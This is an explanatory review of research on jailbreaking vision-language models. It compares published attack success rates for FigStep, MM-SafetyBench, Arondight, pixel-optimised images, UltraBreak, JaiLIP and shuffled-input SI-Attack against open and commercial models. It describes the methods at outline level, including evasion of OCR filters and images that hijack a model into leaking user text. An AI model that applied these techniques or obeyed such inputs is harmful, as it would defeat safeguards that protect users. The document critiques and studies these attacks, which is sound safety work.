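On GPT-4V, with ten tries per question, FigStep succeeded on 17 of the 50 questions (34%), compared with 9 (18%) when the questions were typed. On GPT-4o, OpenAI's next model, it succeeded on 48%, compared with 28% for typed questions. Gong and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on GPT-4V to OpenAI's OCR filter. A variant they designed to get past the filter reached 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o. This supports their explanation, although the variant also changed the typed instructions, which may have contributed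 to the increase. They reported the attack to OpenAI before submitting the paper.

An OCR filter can read the words in an image correctly and still miss the harm. In a separate test, Gong and colleagues ran a public OCR tool on FigStep images, and it detected the text in about 89% of them. OpenAI's moderation tool then classed only 30% of the extracted texts as harmful. Some of the misses are understandable because three of the ten topics were professional advice, which may not warrant flagging.

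### Writing compared with pictures

FigStep puts the whole request in the image, while *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) puts only the key phrase there and refers to the image in the typed question. The benchmark has 1,680 questions on 13 topics, each paired with three images, for a total of 5,040 pairs. One image is a generated picture of the phrase, another shows the phrase in writing, and the third combines the two. GPT-4 judged the models' answers.

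The topics fall into two groups with different rules for judging. For eight of them, such as malware and fraud, an answer was unsafe if it contained harmful content. For the other five, on politics, government decisions and professional advice, an answer was generally unsafe unless the model declined or stated that it wasn't qualified. Averaging the published rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B within each group gives the following:

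| Topics | Typed text only | Key phrase as a picture | Key phrase in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with harmful content | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% |
| Five on politics and advice | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| All 13 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% |

For the harmful topics, writing the phrase in the image raised the success rate almost fivefold, while a picture of it had a small effect. Writing conveys the exact phrase, which a generated picture may not do. The newer open models that Li and colleagues tested, however, refused harmful writing in images more often than harmful pictures.

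The five topics on politics and advice raise the overall average but add little information about images, because LLaVA "failed" most of those questions even when they were typed. An overall attack success rate can therefore look alarming mainly because the test includes questions about investments or health.

A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Some of the 12 open models tested gave few harmful answers because they misread the image or merely described it, so Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model explicitly refused. None of the 12 combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate.

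In a preliminary trial, they paired harmful questions with unrelated photographs. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to only about 5% of the questions on illegal activity and 2% of those on hate speech. Liu, Shang and colleagues measured far higher rates with a blank image, though the two tests used different questions and judges.

A short reminder to refuse harmful questions reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77.3% to 15.7% on a smaller version of MM-SafetyBench. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar reminder against FigStep, the rate stayed at 92% for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B and fell from 82% to 64% for CogVLM. So a defence that works against one kind of written request may do little against another. MM-SafetyBench included no commercial models, and it cautions that its method may work less well on GPT-4 or Gemini.

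### Why results for GPT-4 range from 0.07% to 84.5%

Two studies from 2024 reached nearly opposite conclusions about GPT-4's safety. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 1,445 harmful questions under 11 safety policies and tested 11 models with 29 text attacks and 3 image attacks. Against GPT-4V, FigStep succeeded on one question (0.07%), and the other two image attacks, which altered pixels, never succeeded. Automated text attacks succeeded on at most 2.39% of the questions against GPT-4, so image attacks were no more effective than text attacks in this test.

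Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Arondight*, reported an average of 84.5% on GPT-4 across 14 topics. Arondight is an automated red-teaming system. One model generates harmful pictures, and another learns by reinforcement learning to write varied prompts that fit them. The attack relies on generated scenes more than on written requests, so it differs from FigStep. But the researchers also ran FigStep on GPT-4, which makes a closer comparison possible:

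| Study | Model | Tries per request | Judge | FigStep's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-4V | Ten | People | 34% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Arondight* | GPT-4 | Ten | Highest rate from two toxicity detectors and people | 24.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4V | Apparently one | Llama Guard, an open safety classifier | 0.07% |

The 24.4% is the average of the rates *Arondight* lists for the 14 topics. The paper gives the average as 29.36%, which matches the average for its separate test with follow-up questions.

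OpenAI could have changed GPT-4V's safeguards between these tests, but downloaded copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed the same. On that model, Gong and colleagues measured a success rate of 84.0% for FigStep, while Chen and colleagues measured 25.9%. Differences in the questions, number of tries, judge and other test conditions can therefore shift the result by 58 percentage points, even if the developer fixes nothing.

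The number of tries alone could explain a large difference in success rates. If each try had an independent 4% chance of success, about 34% of requests would succeed at least once in ten tries, so FigStep's 34% on GPT-4V is compatible with a model that refuses almost every time.

The judge matters as well. When Gong and colleagues replaced their human judges with a model, FigStep's rates on three open models fell from 92%, 90% and 82% to 72%, 72% and 64%. *Arondight* made choices that push the rate up. It scored each request by the most toxic of ten answers, then took the highest of three overall rates:

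reported rate = max(rate from detector A, rate from detector B, rate from people)

The judge that flags the most answers therefore determines the result. A toxicity detector also responds to violent or offensive language, so a vivid description of a violent picture might count as a success even if it wouldn't help anyone do harm.

The choice of topics explains only part of Arondight's 84.5% average. It averaged 95.4% on five of the 14 topics: economic harm, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. Without those five, the average would still be 78.4%. On the five topics that the researchers class as highly toxic, such as illegal activity and violence, it averaged 66.2%.

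The choice of attack made a large difference. Under the same scoring, FigStep succeeded 24.4% of the time and Arondight 84.5%. Replacing Arondight's harmful pictures with ordinary ones reduced its success rate to 34.2%, about the same as the 33.5% for text-only attacks, so the harmful pictures seem to account for most of its success.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless placed GPT-4 in the safest of their three classes. Their 84.5% estimates how often an adaptive attacker can succeed with many tries and generous scoring. The 0.07% shows that a fixed attack rarely produced an answer that Llama Guard classified as harmful. Neither figure measures an ordinary user's chance of getting a harmful answer.

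### The same requests in seven languages

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) compared harmful requests sent as typed text with the same requests written in an image and sent with no typed message. They used English requests and machine translations of them into six other languages. They repeated both forms with a known jailbreak instruction in the system message, the text a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. GPT-4o judged the answers.

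The test covered three models in June 2025, of which only GPT-4.1 mini is closed. The researchers drew three samples of 140 requests and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rates for typed text and then for writing in an image, both without the jailbreak instruction:

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
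| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

GPT-4.1 mini resisted typed requests almost equally well in all seven languages. Its weakness appeared only when the request was in an image, and it was much greater outside English. The rate was 5% in English and 32% in Valencian, a regional language of Spain, so an English-only test would have missed the higher rate. Explicit refusals in Valencian also fell from 83% to 51%.

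Derner and Batistič attribute the pattern to gaps in safety training for languages with less training data. This explanation fits Czech, Slovenian and Valencian fairly well, but GPT-4.1 mini also reached 19% in German, which has plenty of data. Poor translations can't by themselves explain the increase from text to image, because both versions used the same translation. Translation quality may still have affected the differences between languages.

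Llama 4 Scout gave harmful answers to 11% of English requests when they were typed but only 4% when they were in images. Adding the jailbreak instruction to requests in images lowered GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful answers in six of the seven languages but raised Llama 4 Scout's in six. GPT-4.1 mini may have learned to recognise the instruction's well-known wording as a warning sign.

### What later FigStep results show about repair

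Later researchers have used FigStep as a baseline for their own attacks. The 2025 figures below come from a study of shuffled words and images, and the 2026 figures come from a comparison of visual attacks with text versions of the same attacks.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-4V: 34%; GPT-4o: 48% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2025 study | GPT-4o: 11.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 29.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 50.6% |
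| 2026 study, best of five tries | GPT-5.2: 3.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 45.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 10.1% |

OpenAI's column suggests steady improvement, and Google's rate fell by about 40 points between two of its Pro models. The 2026 study used best-of-five scoring, so the low results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be explained by too few attempts.

But GPT-4o appears twice, with 48% in the first study and 11.8% in the second. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards without changing the model's name, or the second study may have used easier questions or a stricter judge. We can't tell from the figures which of these explains the difference, and the same doubt applies to the comparisons between model generations. A tester could measure improvement directly only by running the old and new models on the same questions with the same judge, which becomes impossible once a vendor withdraws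 the old model.

Anthropic's column doesn't show that Claude got worse, because the table has no earlier result for the same kind of model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheaper models, and Sonnet is its mid-sized line.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, because the models faced the same test. In a 2026 study, FigStep succeeded about twelve times as often on Claude Haiku 4.5 as on GPT-5.2. The attack had been public for more than two years, yet it still worked on nearly half the requests to one commercial model. None of the three models in that study is its vendor's current flagship, so the results are weak evidence about the newest systems. Vendors publish their own tests of those.

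Even a real fall in FigStep's success rate might reflect a narrow fix, because the attack and its questions are public and a vendor can train a model to refuse that particular layout. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu and colleagues warned that their own method might stop working if developers trained new models on data derived from it. GPT-4.1 mini's results in Valencian show that a model that resists written requests well in English may not do so in other languages.

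Newer benchmarks vary more than the layout. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) labelled each test case by topic, severity of harm, and how well the image and the text each concealed the intent. Testers can use these labels to separate a failure on a dangerous request from one on a question about investments. After testing 17 multimodal models, the researchers still describe combined image and text inputs as an easy way past safeguards built for one kind of input.

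## Altered pixels and the problem of reaching closed models

Anyone who opens a FigStep image can read the request in it. Researchers can also alter an image's pixels so that it looks like an ordinary photograph or coloured noise but makes a model more likely to obey a harmful request typed alongside it.

Altering an image's pixels to attack a model usually requires white-box access to that model, so an attack on GPT, Claude or Gemini depends on an image made using an open model also working on the closed one. Researchers disagree about how often this transfer works, partly because they define success differently.

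### How small changes steer a model

An attack of this kind is an optimisation problem:

minimise L(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image as a list of colour values, and δ is the list of changes to them. The loss L is a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The limit ε caps the change to any single value. Image files usually store colour values from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 means no value can change by more than 16 levels.

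The computer calculates the gradient of the loss L and moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers L. It then pulls back any value that has passed the limit and repeats the process.

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Suppose that moving each value by one level in the right direction lowers a model's refusal score by 0.0001. Moving all of them would lower it by about 15, so a request that scored 10 would fall well below a refusal threshold of 5. In real models the effects don't add up this neatly. Random noise of the same size would do much less, because about half the changes would raise the score and cancel the rest.

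Text can't be adjusted gradually like this, so the computer has to try out substitute words. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared the number of possible text and image inputs for MiniGPT-4, which converts an image into 32 tokens. A text of 32 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^128 possible versions, while the image has about 10^362,507.

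They also ran the same attack with text. It took about 12 times as much computation but didn't lower the loss as far as the image attack did with pixel changes limited to 16/255. They caution that better methods of searching through text may narrow the gap.

### One image for many requests

Qi and colleagues optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 derogatory sentences. Their loss adds up how unlikely the model finds each sentence y when it sees the image:

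L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x) − … − log p(y₆₆ | x)

They then paired the finished image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and read every answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful, counting each of the ten separately.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
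| Altered image, limit 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained insults rather than instructions for crimes, yet the image also made the model more willing to help with violence. An image that works across many requests is called universal. But MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, because even with an ordinary image it gave harmful answers to half the requests about violence and crime.

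A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, which had stricter safety training, had a lower rate of toxic outputs before the attack. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the rate was 9.2% without an attack and 52.3% with an image optimised against the model.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) used the same principle for prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. They trained images against LLaVA to make it output a chosen sentence, send the user's text to an attacker by email, comply with harmful requests, or treat a false statement as true. Each attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The chosen-sentence attack was tested on instructions that hadn't been used in training, and it counted as a success only if the whole output matched the sentence exactly. Some images still reached 100%.

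For the false statement, Bailey and colleagues trained the image to make LLaVA answer as if it had been given a particular written instruction. Earlier researchers had tried to give an image the same internal representation as a text instruction, but the modality gap kept the two representations too far apart. Matching the model's output avoids that problem because the image only needs to produce the same answers as the text.

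Cleaning the image can undo much of this. Qi and colleagues added random noise to their altered images and had an image generator restore them, which tends to erase the fine pattern. For the image with a limit of 64/255, the share of toxic outputs fell from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary image. For the one with a limit of 16/255, it fell less, from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%. They warn that an attacker who knows about the defence might design around it.

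### Forty open models and almost no transfer

Early evidence on whether attacks transfer between models was mixed. Qi and colleagues found that an image built on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, another open model, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. For each pair of models, they reported the result from the best of four images. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use the same language model, Vicuna, and the same type of image encoder, so an attack on one is well suited to the other.

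Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models. They built 18 of these themselves to vary the image encoder, the language model and the training separately. Claude 3 Opus judged whether each answer was harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim, so insults or nonsense didn't count as success.

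Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model, whether or not its language model had received safety training. The image had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. When they optimised single images against groups of eight models, each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it.

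The attack transferred only partially, and only between near-copies of a model. Three models started from the same parameters as the attacked model but were trained on additional data. On these, the altered image raised the harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The effect weakened with further training. A model trained three times as long as the attacked version scored about 40%, not far above its 30% without an attack. Attacking eight near-copies together produced strong transfer to most of the remaining ones, but an attacker doesn't have eight near-copies of GPT or Claude.

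Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image has so many adjustable values that the computer can always find a pattern that works on the particular models it is attacking, without having to find a weakness that all models share. This would explain why white-box attacks are easy but hard to transfer to other models. The researchers don't claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they tested no commercial models.

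Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a 2024 study by Niu and colleagues that had reported successful transfer. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a known refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count. They also gave no success rates for the models without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues typed one of the study's example prompts into LLaVA with no image, they got nearly the same harmful answer.

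### Over 90% success at making models misdescribe images

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Their attack alters a photograph so that a model describes it as a different photograph chosen by the attacker. The attacks that failed on open models had a different aim, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

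The computer needs only image encoders for this. It changes the photograph to make its vector as similar as possible to that of the target photograph t, averaged over m open encoders f:

maximise (1/m) Σ similarity(fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(t)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Li and colleagues improved transfer by comparing random crops of the photograph instead of always using the whole image. This concentrates the changes in recognisable details. Earlier attacks spread the changes more evenly, and commercial models often ignored them or described the picture as blurry or abstract.

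To score the attack, they had the commercial model describe both the altered photograph and the target photograph. They counted the attack as a success if the similarity between the two descriptions exceeded 0.3. They also chose keywords for each target and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered photograph. The table gives the results for 100 photographs with a limit of 16/255.

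| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar description | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| At least one keyword | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| More than half the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |

GPT-4o's 95% rate therefore often reflects a loose resemblance to the target. The rate also depends on how much the photograph may change. It was 82% with a limit of 8/255 and 26% with 4/255. Claude models resisted better throughout, and the attack rate against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 37%.

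The attack clearly transfers to closed models. A method from the 2023 experiment on Google's Bard reached only 9% on GPT-4o in the same test. A wrong description can also do damage, for example if a company uses the model to check photographs or an assistant acts on the description. But nobody asked the models for anything forbidden, so the test didn't measure refusals and the 95% figure isn't a jailbreak rate.

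Changes that mislead a model about what a picture shows probably transfer better than jailbreaks because encoders trained on similar photographs and captions learn to recognise roughly the same things, so a change that misleads several open encoders may well mislead a closed one. A universal jailbreak image has to control how a particular language model responds to the encoder's output, which is likely to vary more between models. Schaeffer and colleagues found some support for this explanation when their jailbreak images failed to transfer between models that differed mainly in how training had connected the encoder to the language model.

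### A jailbreak image that transfers further

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, an attack designed to keep an image from fitting one model too closely. UltraBreak randomly moves, turns and resizes the image during optimisation and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the attack can't rely on exact pixel values. The loss also rewards any output close in meaning to the intended answer, instead of requiring exact words.

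UltraBreak's image starts as random noise, not a photograph, and develops visible shapes that look like letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer to other models because many models learn to read text in images. If so, UltraBreak may have something in common with attacks that put written text in images, such as FigStep.

They built the image using a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested it on five others. A language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. On AdvBench, a set of explicit harmful instructions, the average attack success rate rose from 5.96% without an attack to 52.19%. On the FigStep questions, excluding those on legal, financial and health advice, it rose from 40.57% to 71.05%.

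The attack also rewords the typed request, which could explain part of the increase. Cui and colleagues tested this on four of the five models. On AdvBench, the reworded request succeeded 25.48% of the time alone and 57.64% with the image. LLaVA-1.6 answered 91.15% of the reworded requests without an image. Simply attaching an image can weaken refusals in some open models, so the best comparison is with another optimised image. One made without the random movements and the smoothness penalty succeeded 29.86% of the time. The pattern itself therefore seems to matter, and the near-total failure to transfer between open models no longer holds for every method.

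The results on commercial models are weaker. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly so that the vendors would not block them, and toned down the wording of the prompt.

| Model | No attack | Image made by the method of Qi and colleagues | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 22.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
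| Average | 20.0% | 11.5% | 32.3% |

UltraBreak's average of 32.3% is about 12 percentage points higher than the rate for the same requests with no attack. Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates on open models vary by about 10 points through random sampling alone, so the rise of 10 to 14 points on each model is modest evidence that the attack works. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the image from that of the reworded request. All three models are small or old. UltraBreak generally transferred less well to larger open models, so the flagships may be harder to attack this way.

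The 2023 method lowered the success rate on all three commercial models. It also lowered the rate on Qwen2-VL-7B, the open model Cui and colleagues used to build the image, from 18.41% to 0.95% on the FigStep questions. An image trained to produce insults may push a newer model to write rude or useless text instead of answering the request. Tests that measure toxicity can therefore give very different results from tests that count forbidden answers.

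### JaiLIP and "your business's AI agent"

In June 2026, Florida International University publicised an attack by two of its researchers. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), an article on the university's news site, says that a picture of a panda can act as a skeleton key to "your business's AI agent". It describes the changes to the image as microscopic and says they nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. A reader could easily conclude that the researchers had broken into the commercial assistants that businesses use.

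The research behind the article is a white-box study of two open models from 2023. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, attacked BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 with full access to both. Their method replaces the fixed limit on pixel changes with a penalty:

total loss = average squared change per colour value + c × loss for the harmful sentences

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the image similar to the original and making the attack work. Like Qi and colleagues, they used 66 derogatory sentences as the target and measured toxicity on prompts that tend to provoke it. An automated detector found at least one kind of toxicity in 33.7% of BLIP-2's outputs with an ordinary image and in 69.2% with a JaiLIP image. For MiniGPT-4 the rate rose from 28.0% to 66.4%.

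These figures measure how often the models wrote toxic text, not how often they gave help they should have refused. BLIP-2 was poorly protected even without an attack, since a third of its outputs were already toxic. The tested version uses Vicuna. Qi and colleagues say Vicuna learned refusals from ChatGPT conversations, but Schaeffer and colleagues list it as having had no safety training.

Mia and Amini also ran a test on questions about transport, with GPT-5 as the judge. The university gives an example that is closer to a jailbreak, in which a traffic-light image led BLIP-2 to explain how to run a red light without getting a ticket. But BLIP-2 is an open model that the researchers could optimise against directly.

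The paper's own measurements cast doubt on the claim that the changes are imperceptible. The JaiLIP image scored 0.474 for structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. An image made by the older method with a limit of 16/255 was closer to the original, at 0.598, and still produced toxic text 62.8% of the time. JaiLIP raised that rate by 6.4 percentage points but changed the image more visibly.

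Zimmerman names BLIP-2 as the model tested and doesn't claim that JaiLIP works on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The article places the danger in "open-source or lightly protected systems", which is a fair reading of the research. If a company runs an open model on its own computers, an attacker who finds out which one can download the same model and optimise an image against it. Further training by the company may weaken the attack, but the partial transfer of attacks between near-copies suggests that a little extra training wouldn't reliably stop it.

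## Shuffled words and images against four commercial models

An attacker can also disguise a harmful request by rearranging it. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, cut a request's image into blocks, shuffled the blocks and the words of the text, and sent the result to a model. Their method, SI-Attack, needs only black-box access and doesn't depend on transfer from an open model.

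The name comes from "shuffle inconsistency", the researchers' claim that a model can still understand a shuffled request while its safeguards often miss the harm. On GPT-4o, shuffling raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 20.77% to 68.57%. But each shuffled request had up to ten tries and each original apparently had one, so the extra tries may explain part of the increase.

### A search that uses only the model's answers

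A random order can make a request incomprehensible or leave the harm easy to recognise. SI-Attack searches for an order that avoids both problems. It sends a shuffled version to the model, then passes the answer and the original request to a judge, ChatGPT-3.5, which scores the answer from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means the answer is harmful and fully does what the request asked.

If the score is at least 4, the search stops and counts a success. Otherwise it shuffles the request again, up to a limit of ten queries. After k queries, the result depends only on the best score so far:

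best score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

If four consecutive answers score 1, 2, 1 and 4, the search stops at the fourth and records a success, although the first three tries failed.

SI-Attack draws every new order at random, guided by neither a gradient nor earlier scores. The judge's scores determine only when to stop and which version to keep. Zhao and colleagues call this black-box optimisation, but it is closer to repeated sampling, so the number of tries is especially important for interpreting the results.

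### Evidence that models understand shuffled requests

Zhao and colleagues first tested text and pictures separately, using questions about illegal activity from MM-SafetyBench, which moves the key phrase of a question into an image. Shuffling the text raised the average scores of two open models, LLaVA-NEXT from 2.48 to 3.32 and InternVL-2 from 1.65 to 3.38. Shuffling the picture raised the scores of both these models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 0.52 to 1.21 points. A model can hardly give a harmful answer that fits a request without understanding it, so the high scores support the claim that models understand shuffled inputs.

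The comparison somewhat favours shuffling, because the researchers shuffled each text three times and kept the highest score. They also used a single score for both understanding and safety, so a low score could mean that the model refused or that it was confused. They cite earlier studies of tasks such as matching images with captions as evidence that models generally cope with shuffled input. A more direct test would be to have the models restate shuffled requests and count the mistakes.

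Zhao and colleagues also recorded InternVL-2's activations for original and shuffled harmful requests at every layer and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The two groups overlapped in the early layers and separated in the deeper ones. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model reacts differently to the two kinds of request and that this difference leads to the harmful answers.

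The plot is weak evidence for the second part of that claim because it contains only harmful requests. Shuffled harmless requests might separate from their originals in the same way, in which case the separation would reflect the strange word order rather than safety. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the activations would restore refusals, a test that Liu, Shang and colleagues ran in their experiments with blank images.

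They also compared shuffling with other distortions. In the text, they replaced, inserted and deleted words, swapped in synonyms and added punctuation. They masked, flipped, blurred and recoloured the images. All these changes raised the scores to some degree, and shuffling raised them most. The weakness therefore extends beyond word order, which fits the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

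Zhao and colleagues suggest that the other distortions either destroyed too much of the meaning or changed too little to affect the refusals. In a further test on GPT-4o, as they cut the picture into more pieces, the attack success rate fell from 80.41% to 64.94%, slightly below the 67.01% they got by shuffling only the text. This fits the first half of their explanation, since the many small pieces presumably no longer conveyed anything, leaving only the shuffled text to contribute.

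### Results on two sets of requests

The main experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. The requests included MM-SafetyBench and the HADES set, which contains 750 requests on five topics, including violence, self-harm and privacy. HADES is an attack that Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) presented in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. They designed it to hide the harmful intent of a typed request in a crafted image that also amplifies that intent. It originally succeeded 90.26% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 71.60% on Gemini Pro Vision, an early Gemini model.

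The table gives the attack success rates before and after shuffling.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, original | MM-SafetyBench, shuffled | HADES, original | HADES, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.77% | 68.57% | 5.33% | 60.53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.50% | 47.20% | 0.40% | 10.27% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.07% | 71.25% | 4.00% | 65.47% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 33.04% | 68.63% | 10.27% | 82.67% |

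The MM-SafetyBench averages combine topics with very different success rates. On GPT-4o, shuffled requests succeeded about 32% of the time on four topics (legal advice, financial advice, health advice and government decisions) and about 87% of the time on the other nine. Those four topics raised the averages in the original MM-SafetyBench study but lower them here, because ChatGPT-3.5 checked responses for harm that matched the request and found less of it on those topics.

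On both sets, the researchers shuffled the typed text and the picture but left the writing in the image intact, so the models could still read the key phrase. For unshuffled questions about illegal activity, adding the written phrase lowered the success rate against GPT-4o from 13.40% to 3.09%. For shuffled ones, it raised the rate from 80.41% to 92.78%. The phrase may help the model recognise the harm in an ordinary request, but mainly help it work out what the attacker wants in a shuffled one.

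However, the attack can work even when the writing is broken up. When the researchers shuffled FigStep images, in which the writing contains the whole request, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 11.80% to 59.20%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SI-Attack gets past both the commercial models' outer safety guardrails and their safety training, but their black-box tests can't separate the two. Tests on the open models, which the researchers ran from published parameters, provide clearer evidence about safety training. On MM-SafetyBench, the attack's success rate against InternVL-2 rose from 40.30% to 71.01%. Against VLGuard, a model fine-tuned to resist jailbreaks that use images, it rose from 9.52% to 40.77%. Larger models weren't safer on the illegal-activity questions, where the attack succeeded about 70% of the time against versions of InternVL-2 with 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters.

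### Claude and the HADES requests

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to nearly half the shuffled MM-SafetyBench requests but to only 10.27% of the shuffled HADES requests. None of the other three models showed such a drop, and Qwen-VL-Max did worse on HADES than on MM-SafetyBench.

Zhao and colleagues guess that an outer filter caused the difference. The typed part of a HADES request often contains openly offensive words such as "violence" or "abuse", while MM-SafetyBench and FigStep mostly avoid them. Shuffling changes only the order of the words, so a filter that looks for particular words would work equally well on the original and shuffled versions.

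The conjecture fits the numbers, but the researchers didn't test it. Claude's safety training could also have made it sensitive to the offensive words. The researchers used Claude through Amazon's cloud service and GPT-4o through Microsoft's, so any filter might have belonged to the cloud provider rather than the model's developer. They could have narrowed the possibilities by replacing the offensive words with neutral ones and leaving everything else unchanged.

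Later tests show the same pattern on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. *DMN* (2026) introduces an attack that uses several images at once and also reruns older attacks. HADES succeeded 0.13% of the time, or on one request in 750, and the MM-SafetyBench attack succeeded 15.24% of the time. The new attack succeeded on 94.53% of the HADES requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Claude's resistance to HADES therefore seems to depend much more on how the attack presents a request than on the subject. A word filter could explain this, but the model may instead have learned to refuse requests in that style.

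### Shuffled text did more than shuffled images

Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the attack one at a time to find out which mattered. They used GPT-4o and the illegal-activity questions, this time with no text in the images.

| What the researchers shuffled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.40% |
| Image only | 35.05% |
| Text only | 67.01% |
| Image and text | 80.41% |

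The percentages are based on 97 requests, so each request counts for about one percentage point. Although the paper presents the attack as multimodal, shuffling the text alone produced most of the effect on GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that the models' safety is weaker for text than for images.

Shuffling words is a stronger change than shuffling a picture, though. A sentence of twelve different words has about 479 million possible orders, and most of them look nothing like the original. A picture cut into a few large blocks has far fewer arrangements, and each block still shows a recognisable part of the scene. The 67.01% and 35.05% measure only these two changes, and disguising the picture differently might have narrowed the gap.

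*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), a separate study that used a different method, also found text-only attacks more effective than multimodal ones. It tested both on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, its statistical model estimates a success probability of 19.1% for text-only prompts and 2.1% for multimodal prompts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates are 4.9% and 1.6%.

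### How much ten tries can explain

Zhao and colleagues don't state how many times they tried each unshuffled request. They compare the unshuffled results with a test in which they sent a single random shuffle "without additional query", which suggests they tried each unshuffled request once. If so, the increase from 13.40% to 80.41% reflects both the shuffling and nine more tries.

If every try at an unshuffled request had an independent 13.40% chance of success, the best-of-ten rate would be

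1 − (1 − 0.134)^10 = 1 − 0.866^10 = 0.763

So ten tries without any shuffling could in principle reach about 76%, close to the full attack's 80.41%. Extra tries alone might explain the image-only result of 35.05%, which is far below this limit.

The 76% is an upper limit, because the tries are correlated: a request that fails once is more likely to be one that the model almost always refuses. Three invented cases with the same average chance of 13.4% show how much this matters:

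| Chance of success on each try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|
| 13.4% for every request | 76% |
| 26.8% for half the requests, none for the rest | 48% |
| 100% for 13.4% of the requests, none for the rest | 13.4% |

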